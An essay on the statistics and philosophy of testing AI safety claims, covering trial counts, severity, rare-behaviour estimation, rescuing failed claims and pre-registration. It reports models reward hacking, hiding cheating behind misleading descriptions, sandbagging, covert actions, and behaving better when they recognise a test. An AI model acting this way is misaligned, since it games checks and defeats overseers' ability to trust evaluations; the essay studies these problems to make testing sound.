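To refute the claim, the assessor has to calculate how often a model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed at least as many times as the tested model did. It would produce six or more successes 8.3% of the time, which is above the 5% limit, and seven or more 3.3% of the time. Seven or more successes therefore refute the claim, and one to six leave it undecided. The table shows how often each outcome would occur for models with different true rates.

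| True rate | Supported (0 successes) | Undecided (1 to 6) | Refuted (7 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 60% | 39% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | 20% | 80% |

The undecided column is uncomfortably large. A model that misbehaves at half the threshold rate will probably end up there, and so will one that misbehaves at twice the threshold rate. If the agreement mentions only support and refutation, then after four successes the developer will correctly say that the claim hasn't been refuted, and the assessor will correctly say that it hasn't been supported.

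The agreement therefore has to assign the burden of proof. If an undecided result counts against the developer, a model with a true rate of 0.5% will fail 78% of the time. If it counts against the assessor, a model with a true rate of 2% will pass 61% of the time. For most models near the threshold, this choice matters more than anything that happens in the test. Who should bear the burden depends on how bad each mistake would be, which the parties may disagree about.

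Whichever side an undecided result goes against, it shouldn't be recorded as a refutation. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, makes the same distinction when testing whether an algorithm predicts what its designers intended and not, say, an applicant's race. The test has a strict standard for declaring an algorithm valid. When an algorithm doesn't meet that standard, Coston calls the result inconclusive, because the test can miss valid algorithms.

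The parties can shrink the undecided zone by running more trials. With 3,000 trials and the same threshold, up to 20 successes support the claim and 40 or more refute it. The test would then support the claim 92% of the time if the model's true success rate were 0.5%, and almost always refute it if the rate were 2%. But the parties must choose the larger number of trials before testing starts. An assessor who runs 300 trials, dislikes the result and keeps adding trials until it changes is more likely to get the wanted result by chance.

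A sequential test lets the assessor look at the results after every trial without this problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test. After each trial, the assessor divides the probability of the results so far if the true rate were, for example, 0.1% by their probability if it were 1%. Each clean trial multiplies this ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. To keep both kinds of error to about 5%, the assessor stops testing when the ratio reaches 19, which supports the claim, or gives up trying to support the claim when the ratio falls to 1/19.

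The assessor can stop after 326 trials if none succeeds, and each success adds about 255 more. A fixed-length test with similar guarantees would take 628 trials and allow two successes. For a model whose true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test takes roughly 400 trials on average. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability really is absent. Someone still has to bear the burden of proof, because a ratio of 1/19 shows only that the results fit a rate of 1% much better than a rate of 0.1%. The true rate could still be 0.5%, which would make the claim true.

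### How severe was the test?

Two models can both produce clean results yet deserve very different amounts of trust. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has built an account of evidence around this point. Her minimal requirement, in *Severe Testing* (2019), is that a conjecture hasn't passed a severe test if people have done little or nothing that would have refuted it.

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, make the requirement exact. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if, were it false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well. Severity is the probability in that second condition. For a clean result and a claim that the rate is below *p*₀, any success at all would have agreed less well, so the formula is short:

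severity = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)^*n*

This uses the boundary case, where the true rate is exactly *p*₀. The test would have been even more likely to expose a higher rate.

Suppose one assessor runs 20 trials and another runs 300, and neither sees a success. For the claim that the rate is below 1%, the 20-trial test has a severity of 18% and the 300-trial test has a severity of 95%. If the true rate were just above 1%, 20 trials would still produce no successes about four times in five. A developer who truthfully reports "no harmful responses in testing" after 20 trials has therefore provided almost no evidence that the rate is below 1%.

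Severity depends on the test, the result and the claim together, so a small test can still support a weaker claim. The same 20 clean trials pass the claim "below 14%" with 95% severity. The result matters too. If the assessor with 300 trials had seen one success, the severity for the 1% claim would have been 80%. Statistical power, by contrast, doesn't depend on the result, because testers calculate it before they have any data.

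Like Mayo and Spanos, Popper insisted on severe tests, but he held that passing them only shows how a theory has performed so far and gives no warrant for relying on it. Mayo and Spanos think that a low chance of error does give such a warrant. Anyone who uses a test result to justify releasing a model needs Mayo and Spanos to be right, because the test is meant to show how the model will behave after release.

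*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, a reply to Mayo and Spanos, shows that severity does not converge as samples grow unless the required level rises with the sample size. A fixed 95% requirement passes a model exactly on the threshold about one time in twenty, no matter how many trials the assessor runs. Parties who can run very large samples therefore have good reason to ask for more than 95%.

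For some claims, no simple formula gives the number of tests needed. If a developer claims that its model isn't secretly pursuing its own aims, nobody knows how often a model that was doing so would reveal it in a trial. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a practical substitute, which is to plant misaligned behaviour in similar models and see whether the test catches it. If an assessor planted a flaw in ten models and the test exposed six, the test's severity for flaws of that kind would be roughly 60%. The post argues that existing exercises of this kind do not yet strongly support the claim that alignment tests are reliable. The method's obvious weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

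### When 300 trials are not really 300

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the assessor writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times. If Heron responds the same way to all ten versions of a request, the 300 trials give only as much information as 30, and a clean result rules out only rates above 9.5%. If the results for the ten versions are correlated but not identical, the usual correction from survey statistics gives an effective sample of *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of versions per request and *r* is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials give as much information as about 55 independent ones, and a clean result rules out only rates above about 5%.

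Sending the same request many times does show how often that request works. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without tricks to get round refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers at random for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The order of the models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B looked no worse than Qwen2.5-7B on single answers, but failed on more requests when each was sampled 10,000 times.

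The agreement has to specify whether the rate is measured per answer or per request, and how many attempts each request gets. For misuse, the rate per request often reflects the danger better.

Running more tests also doesn't make the test tasks more like real use. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, examines when a subset of tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family. For tests that span several environments, the number of samples required depends on how much the environments differ. An assessor who has tested only one environment has no statistical basis for a claim about the others.

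OpenAI has measured this error. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, deleted the last answer and had the new model write another. An automatic grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those users later encountered. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its GPT-5-series forecasts.

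The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. If OpenAI had claimed a rate below 10 per 100,000, the simulation would have appeared to support this false claim. More trials wouldn't have helped, because the error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

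On the score the researchers had registered in advance, the simulation also failed to beat the simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. It was more useful for large changes, predicting the direction correctly 84% of the time when a rate changed by at least half.

Weak elicitation causes a similar problem, because 299 clean trials in a clumsy harness put a 1% ceiling only on Heron's rate in that harness. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic underestimate their models because they elicit too little, and that their reports don't give outsiders enough information to tell by how much.

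Kaur's calculations suggest that better elicitation usually helps more than additional trials. If an attack method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure of that method is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary benchmark used to distinguish a 0.1% rate of unsafe answers from a 0.05% rate. A method that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model is useless for this purpose, despite its high success rate. These percentages are illustrative. In practice, the assessor would have to estimate them by trying the method on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and few such models exist for the most serious dangers.

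### Testing one version after another

Developers usually test a checkpoint, train it further and test again. Suppose Heron's developer puts five successive versions through independent tests, each with a 5% chance of refuting a true claim. If the claim is true of all five versions, the chance that at least one test refutes it is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The developer could then spend weeks trying to fix a problem the model doesn't have.

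Repeating the test can also help a developer who wants a pass. A model whose true rate is exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of a clean result on 300 trials. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the best result, the chance that at least one is clean rises to 22%. Mayo's *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) makes the general point that cherry-picking and multiple testing raise the probability of error, even though each published calculation may look sound. The severity of the published test is then far below 95%, because the procedure would probably have produced a pass after enough repetitions. An agreement can prevent this by requiring the developer to report every run.

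The standard remedy for false refutations is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five tests, each is allowed a 1% error rate instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false refutation to at most 5%. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), a study of small language models told to underperform, applied the correction to 12 tests, covering three models in four subject areas. It divided an error limit of 0.01 among them, so each test needed a p-value below 0.000833, and it required at least three such results before declaring an effect.

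Assessors should know before they sign that the correction makes a false claim harder to refute. On Heron's 300-trial test, it raises the number of successes needed for a refutation from seven to nine, which lowers the chance of catching a model whose true rate is 2% from 39% to 15%. If the parties apply the same 1% limit to the supporting side, a clean test needs 459 trials instead of 299.

Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. If the developer claims that every version released this year stays below 1%, all five tests address one claim and the correction makes sense. If each version comes with its own claim and users will only use the latest, there is a good case for judging the latest on its own test and accepting an occasional false alarm. The parties need to decide this before they know which version will do badly.

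### Behaviour too rare to see in a test

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about ten failures daily. Supporting a claim that the rate is lower would take roughly 300,000 trials without a failure. Kaur calculates that a benchmark with 100,000 independent trials can't provide even modest evidence that a harm is half as common as feared if the feared rate is below about 1 in 70,000. OpenAI puts the limit of its own simulation at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur.

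One way is to extrapolate from the requests already tested. A request that fails once may still have a small chance of producing the dangerous behavior. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this chance for every request in a test set, put the chances on a suitable logarithmic scale and fitted a straight line to the ten highest. Extending the line predicts how likely the worst request is to produce the behavior among many more requests than anyone has tested.

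The researchers, working at Anthropic with Claude models of the time, used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000. For misuse, 86% of those forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of tests on the single worst request, 72% did, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, which would make a model look safer than it is. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, but a determined attacker has good reason to send different ones.

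Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate. They alter the model's internal activity to make it unsafe, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The average weight across all sampled answers, with harmless ones counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers.

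With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside assessors often lack. Each estimate also applies only to one exact request, and a harmless-looking rewording could shift it by several orders of magnitude. If the unsafe version rarely fails in the way the original does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error won't be visible in the data.

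*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works on closed models because it needs only prompts and replies. A second model defines a random distribution of prompts. The method keeps the prompts whose replies come closest to the bad behaviour, searches near them for prompts whose replies come closer still, and repeats. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the behaviour at the last stage has a probability of 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced wastefully long output.

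The resulting probability applies to prompts that the procedure generated, and Eshra and colleagues state that it does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Two parties could still use it to compare models or to refute a claim about that same distribution of prompts, but not to refute a claim about what customers will see.

OpenAI's researchers have come closest to properly claiming that a rare behaviour is absent in real use. One of their registered predictions for GPT-5.4 was that no new type of misalignment would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of 0.00286% (about 1 in 35,000) or more. In their sample of about 700,000 items, a type that common should appear about 20 times, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new types brings the total chance of missing one to 5%, as in the Bonferroni correction. The audit found no new type, so it did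 not refute the prediction.

The calculation assumes that the audit will catch any new type that appears ten times or more. The researchers' evidence is that an audit of a simulated deployment would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. If a subtler kind of misalignment could appear ten times undetected, the 5% figure is too low, and increasing the sample size won't show by how much.

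## How are failed claims rescued, and does pre-registration prevent it?

A developer can often save a claim that has failed a test by changing something else. Suppose Heron's developer says that the model refuses at least 900 of 1,000 listed prompts, and the assessor counts 700 refusals. The claim and the count can't both be right, but logic alone doesn't settle which one to give up. In *Falsifiability*, Popper lists four ways to save a theory in this position. He called them conventionalist stratagems, after the philosophers who held that scientific laws are chosen conventions that no observation can overturn.

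| Popper's rescue | What Heron's developer might say about the 700 |
|---|---|
| Add a special explanation | The servers were overloaded that day, which weakened the refusals |
| Change a definition | A reply that gives only general information is a refusal too |
| Doubt the experimenter | The assessor's automatic grader can't recognise a polite refusal |
| Doubt the theorist | The critics have misread what the claim implies, as a forthcoming risk analysis will show |

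Any of these replies could be true, and Popper admitted that he had no logical argument against someone who always gives them. He also accepted that nobody can tell from a theory's wording alone whether it is refutable, because that depends on how its defenders treat it. The claim about 900 prompts is precise, but it becomes as safe from refutation as "low risk" if the developer answers every bad count with one of these replies. Popper proposed that people who want to learn from tests agree not to use the stratagems and retest any theory saved with one.

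### Which rescues are legitimate?

Popper accepted a special explanation only if it makes the theory more testable, so that the theory forbids more with the addition than without it. The explanation that the servers were overloaded could meet this standard, but the developer would have to predict that the same prompts will produce at least 900 refusals on quiet servers and that refusals will drop again under a heavy load. The assessor can check both predictions. If the developer says only that something must have gone wrong that day, the claim forbids less than it did, because the same excuse would cover the next bad count.

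It can be hard to tell which kind of explanation is being offered. Popper's example of a bad one came from the physicists FitzGerald and Lorentz, who suggested that moving objects shrink slightly to explain why a famous experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through space. Popper wrote that this had no falsifiable consequences, but later admitted in a footnote that he was wrong. If he could misjudge his own example, a developer and an assessor will probably disagree about theirs. They can avoid some of these arguments by requiring that any new explanation come with a prediction and a date for testing it.

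Changing a definition is also allowed, but Popper treated the result as a new theory that needs testing from the beginning. A developer who widens the definition of "refusal" after seeing the replies already knows how those replies will score under it, so the new claim needs to be tested on new prompts.

Doubts about the experimenter need to be tested with a counter-experiment. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the testers gave four models chances to sabotage safety research, and an automatic grader flagged some of the runs. People then read a sample of the flagged transcripts and found only false alarms.

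The other case had the opposite result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through tasks that tempt a model to cheat. A grader marked some runs as cheating, and peralice at first thought the grader had bugs, because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest. Peralice then found that the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from the code, and that the difference hid what the code was doing, so the grader was right. Doubting the grader was reasonable in both cases, but someone had to read the work itself to settle the question.

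Popper said that we can disregard a theorist's bare appeal to arguments that someone may discover later. By that standard, a forthcoming risk analysis should carry no weight until it is available.

He allowed one exception to his rules. He thought it "quite harmless" to assume that a measurement was an error if it can't be repeated, because the assumption concerns one event and leaves the theory as it was. That assumption is sensible in physics, but on Heron's page it would let the developer dismiss a rare completed run as an error, when the criterion is meant to catch such runs. The parties should allow a run to be called an error only if the logs show what the error was.

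### The time horizon that fell from 13 hours to 6

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time it typically takes a person) at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a given reliability. According to OpenAI's May 2026 playbook, GPT-5.4's successes at first implied a horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, where a model gets credit by exploiting the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Counting only the successes without reward hacking lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

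If a developer had claimed a horizon below 8 hours, the first estimate would have refuted the claim and the corrected estimate would have supported it, even though both used the same model and the same runs. This raises the question of whether the correction rescued a failed claim.

The explanation that these successes came from exploiting the scorer passes Popper's test in form. Other people can check it by reading the transcripts, and it makes the new prediction that the model will succeed less often on those tasks once someone has closed the loopholes. METR had no claim of its own to save, and readers can see both numbers.

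The same correction would be more suspect if it came from a developer that had seen the 13 and needed something below 8. One warning sign is a review that looks for mistakes in only one direction. OpenAI's playbook also warns of broken tasks, where missing files or unfair scoring cause a model to fail at things it can do. If reviewers check only the successes, every correction lowers the score, which in a test of dangerous abilities makes the model look safer.

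Reviewers must also decide how to count runs in which the model exploited a loophole. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs with 40 honest successes, 20 exploits and 40 failures, the success rate is 60% if the exploits count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. The 40% figure may be too low, because the model might have succeeded without the shortcut. The 50% figure assumes that the model would have done as well on those 20 runs as it did on the rest. The assessor can avoid both problems by closing the loophole and repeating the runs, but this costs more.

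A rule written beforehand could have defined an exploit as a success that earned credit without the work the instructions asked for. Two reviewers who didn't know the threshold would read all the successes and an equal number of failures. The assessor would repair faulty tasks, repeat the affected runs and publish the estimate both with and without the exploits. If the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the threshold, the result would be undecided until the repeats were finished. If there were no money for repeats, the side with the burden of proof would lose. With a threshold of 8 hours, GPT-5.4's two estimates would have left the claim undecided.

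The claim discussed so far is about ability. If the developer had instead claimed that GPT-5.4 does not exploit flaws in its tests, the same runs would have refuted that claim. An agreement covering both claims needs to specify that a run excluded when testing one still counts when testing the other.

### When the model recognises the test

Even when nobody disputes the scoring, passing a test supports a claim about real use only if the model acts in real use as it did in the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, puts this assumption in doubt.

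Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also summarises in the playbook, is a good example. Apollo tested whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it understood that high scores might lead to its release being blocked or to its developers removing some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition.

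A model that suspects a test of its honesty has a reason to answer honestly even if it would otherwise sandbag, so the signs of awareness in 52% of samples weaken the result. Suppose the same share held for the third task, where 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if all the wrong answers fell among the 48% of samples without signs of awareness, the model was right in more than 99% of those. The result is still fairly reassuring, unless the model also recognised the test in samples where its reasoning didn't mention it.

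That possibility is hard to rule out. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The gap between what a model mentions and what it can detect is large. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. In the tests for scheming, it identified nearly every record, but its reasoning had explicitly mentioned an alignment test in only 27% of samples. A model that recognises a test when asked may not have considered the question during the task, so the true rate of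 awareness probably lies between those figures.

Several results suggest that models look better than they are when they are aware of being evaluated. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), that reducing a model's awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while increasing awareness reduced it. A study with OpenAI, listed among Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, found that special training cut the rate of covert actions by the model o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but its researchers say awareness of the situation could explain part of the drop.

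In quick, tentative tests by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A developer who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that sentence could have truthfully reported a rate below 10%, though the rate was about five times as high without it.

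### Models that do worse in tests

OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a test of whether models working on long tasks respect warnings they come across. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied did worse in the test than in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gaps ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points, and the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 23% in real use.

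The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. This makes sense, since a model that thinks the warning is a trick has a reason to ignore it.

These numbers alone don't prove that the guesses caused the failures, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it. The test cases were only approximately paired with real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample.

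A developer could easily have rescued the claim by saying that the model failed the safety test because it thought the test was about something else. By Popper's rule this explanation is legitimate, even though it sounds like a poor excuse, because it implies that the model will do better when it knows the purpose and better in real use, and both turned out to be true. It would still be a mistake to accept the explanation for another model without repeating the checks. It would also be a mistake to rely only on the test in which the model is told the purpose, because a model that respects warnings when told to expect them may not do so otherwise. Data from real use are better evidence, but they may not exist before release.

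OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, builds on this study. As Infobae reports, OpenAI now says that awareness can make a test overstate or understate how often a model will misbehave. Each generation of models is also better at noticing inconsistent tool responses and artificial data, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look fake to the next. A falsification criterion that relies on a realistic test therefore can't simply be copied from one model to its successor.

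### Writing awareness into a criterion

The parties could first agree that a clean run supports the claim only if the model showed no sign of recognising the test. This rule means that more runs are needed. If 52% of 300 clean runs show such signs, the remaining 144 rule out only failure rates above about 2%, whereas all 300 would have ruled out rates above 1%. To get 299 usable runs, the assessor would need about 620 in total.

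If a model does something dangerous while apparently aware of a test, the run should normally still count against the claim. The developer could contest that with an explanation like Hsu and Arnesen's, but would have to test the explanation by a date set in the agreement.

Removing runs works only if awareness is visible, so the parties also need a check that doesn't depend on what the model mentions. They could repeat part of the test with a sentence saying that it is a test, as peralice did, and agree on the largest difference they will tolerate. If the limit were ten percentage points, Fable 5.1 would be within it and Fable 5.2 well outside, so a pass by Fable 5.2 would be void. But a model that already recognises every test will behave the same with or without the sentence, so a small difference is reassuring only if there are other reasons to think the test looks real.

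Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute show how an assessor can look for such reasons. Their test set-up imitated the coding tool Claude Code. When they ran ordinary tasks through it and asked models to tell the results from records of real use, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to tell from real use. The testers distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic setting, which they can reduce, from awareness that comes from the task. A model asked to work on something dangerous may suspect a test however realistic the setting, and may suspect one in real use as well.

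They found no sabotage, and also reported how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17% of cases with reasoning switched on, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36%. They call their result initial evidence, which seems right.

The parties should also choose one way to count mentions of a test before they see which gives the most flattering result. In this set-up, the model that runs the test can retry a conversation if the tested model mentions a test. Counting only the last version of each conversation would miss the earlier mentions, so Souly and colleagues measured mentions separately in the last version, in any version and as an average across versions.

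Making a low rate of visible awareness a condition of release would be unwise, though, because developers could meet it by training models to stop mentioning tests. Hobbhahn warned that attempts to fix the problem might make awareness less visible but no less common.

### What registration did in medicine and psychology

Most of these remedies depend on writing rules down before the results arrive. Researchers in medicine and psychology have tried this on a large scale through pre-registration, which means making a dated record of their hypothesis, method and planned analysis before they collect data.

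In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers who register a trial there have to name the main outcome in advance. Before that, a team whose drug failed to prevent heart attacks could more easily present another measure as its original main outcome.

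However, other things also changed between the two periods. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add a benefit. Researchers may also have found the most effective drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations. For example, the share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo had not changed, and industry sponsorship made no difference to the results. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but nobody can say how much.

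Registration also doesn't ensure that researchers keep to the plan. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, 67 in all, against its protocol or registry entry. They reported in 2019 that 58 trials had discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes the researchers had specified, and each paper added about five new outcomes without saying so. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that forbid undisclosed changes to outcomes, but they published only 23 of the 58 letters. COMPare could detect the changes only because the plans were on record.

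Psychologists had their own reasons to try registration. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. While 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, only 36% of the repeats did. Some journals now offer a strict form of registration called a registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds.

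Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The data supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The format may not explain the whole gap, because over half of the registered reports were replications and researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt. The replications explain little of the gap, though, since the data supported the hypothesis in only 50% of the registered reports that tested new ideas.

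A registered report combines a fixed plan with a promise to publish. Ordinary pre-registration has only the plan, and the evidence for it is weaker. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects. The promise to publish therefore probably matters a great deal. For an AI safety test, the nearest equivalent would be an assessor's right to publish the result, whatever it is.

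### Rubin's objection

The philosophical case for pre-registration rests on severity, the probability that a test would have exposed a false claim. If researchers can change their analysis in secret, outsiders can't judge how severe the test was. Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* that this argument fails in two situations.

The first is when we understand severity as Popper did. Popper measured it by dividing the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability on background knowledge alone:

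severity = p(*e*, given *h* and *b*) / p(*e*, given *b*)

Here *e* is the evidence, *h* the hypothesis and *b* the background knowledge. Suppose Heron refuses 950 of the 1,000 prompts. A result that good has a probability of 95% if the developer's account of its safety training is true, and 5% given only what people know about similar models. The severity is then 19, whether the developer made the prediction last year or invented it this morning, and whether it tried one set of prompts or fifty. The registration date does not affect any term in the formula.

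Popper also required a sincere attempt at refutation. Rubin argues that sincerity here describes the test, not the researcher's state of mind. A test is sincere if the predicted result would be surprising without the theory and an accepted rival theory predicts something different. Other scientists can judge both conditions from the published paper. If a researcher is biased, rivals with different biases will attack the work.

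Mayo thinks this isn't enough. In a passage from her 2018 book that Rubin quotes, she replies that someone who cherry-picks is not sincerely trying to find flaws, and that Popper's approach leaves readers to judge whether this has happened. On her account, we need to know about the other 49 sets of prompts the developer tried, and a registered plan helps us find out. Rubin accepts that registration is useful for this if one takes Mayo's view.

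For AI safety claims, Mayo's view seems better. Popper relied on rivals being able to repeat the work, but outsiders usually can't rerun a developer's private tests on an unreleased model. Even if Rubin is right about the formula, it only measures how strongly a good result supports a theory. Popper did think timing mattered for deciding which bad results a theory's defenders will accept as a refutation, and he wanted those criteria laid down beforehand.

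Rubin's other argument uses Mayo's definition of severity and is harder to answer. Most researchers treat a registered plan as something they may change for good reasons, such as data that don't suit the planned statistical test. But severity depends on how the whole procedure would perform if someone repeated it many times. Different problems would come up in different repetitions and lead to different changes, and nobody can list them all. The chance of error is therefore unknown, just as it would be without registration. Forbidding changes doesn't help, because researchers would then sometimes have to use a test that doesn't suit the data.

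Changes to pre-registered plans are common. Rubin cites reviews that found at least one departure from the plan in 59% to 93% of pre-registered psychology studies, depending on the sample. Rubin also cites a combined analysis of 1,113 studies, mostly clinical trials, in which 41% to 75% had a discrepancy in their outcomes.

Daniël Lakens, who defends pre-registration on Mayo's principles, has replied that other researchers can judge each change on its merits by asking which other analyses would have been defensible and whether those would have led to a different conclusion. Rubin answers that this ignores what the researcher would have done with different data. He is right, but most decisions don't require an exact error rate. If a claim fails under the registered analysis and under every reasonable alternative, the parties have good reason to doubt it.

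OpenAI's forecast of GPT-5.4's behaviour shows what happens when the alternatives disagree. One registered hypothesis in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* was that simulated conversations predict misbehaviour better than a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. The p-value depends on which version of the forecasts one uses:

| Forecasts used | p-value |
|---|---|
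| Registered on 6 March, before release | 0.135 |
| Revised on 20 April, before the researchers saw the outcomes | 0.006 |
| Corrected after they saw the outcomes | 0.047 |

At the usual 5% level, the original forecasts fail, the revised ones pass easily and the corrected ones just pass, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers had good reasons for both changes. They first made the simulation more realistic, and later found a mistake in their calculation for the rival method. Correcting it made their own method look worse. They state that the last result should not count as confirmation. Without the registration, readers would have seen only that result. Registration did not prevent the changes, but it let readers see that the verdict depended on them.

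Rubin accepts that a fixed plan can work where testers understand their procedure very well, as in factory quality control. Testing a finished AI model is similar in some ways, because the weights don't change and the parties can choose the threshold and the number of runs. But new models often do things in tests that nobody expected, as GPT-5.4's reward hacking illustrates. A sensible compromise is to also register likely changes to the plan, with a rule for each. For example, if more than 5% of runs crash, the assessor repeats them all on a new server. The more of these changes the parties register, the fewer unknown paths remain for Rubin's argument to apply to.

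### Searching through settings

Experiments on AI models are far cheaper to repeat than heart trials, which makes selective reporting easier. Vaccaro proposes pre-registration for behavioural experiments with AI agents, such as studies of how models negotiate or respond to moral dilemmas. In these experiments, a researcher can vary the wording of the prompt, the model, the randomness of its answers, the number of retries and the treatment of refusals. Each combination takes seconds and costs pennies to try, and the researcher can publish one without mentioning the others.

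To show how much the choice of settings matters, Vaccaro tested models under 2,430 combinations of settings for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed the human pattern and presented this as a robust finding. Developers have the same freedom in safety tests. If a developer tried 2,430 settings and each had a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model by luck, about 120 would pass it.

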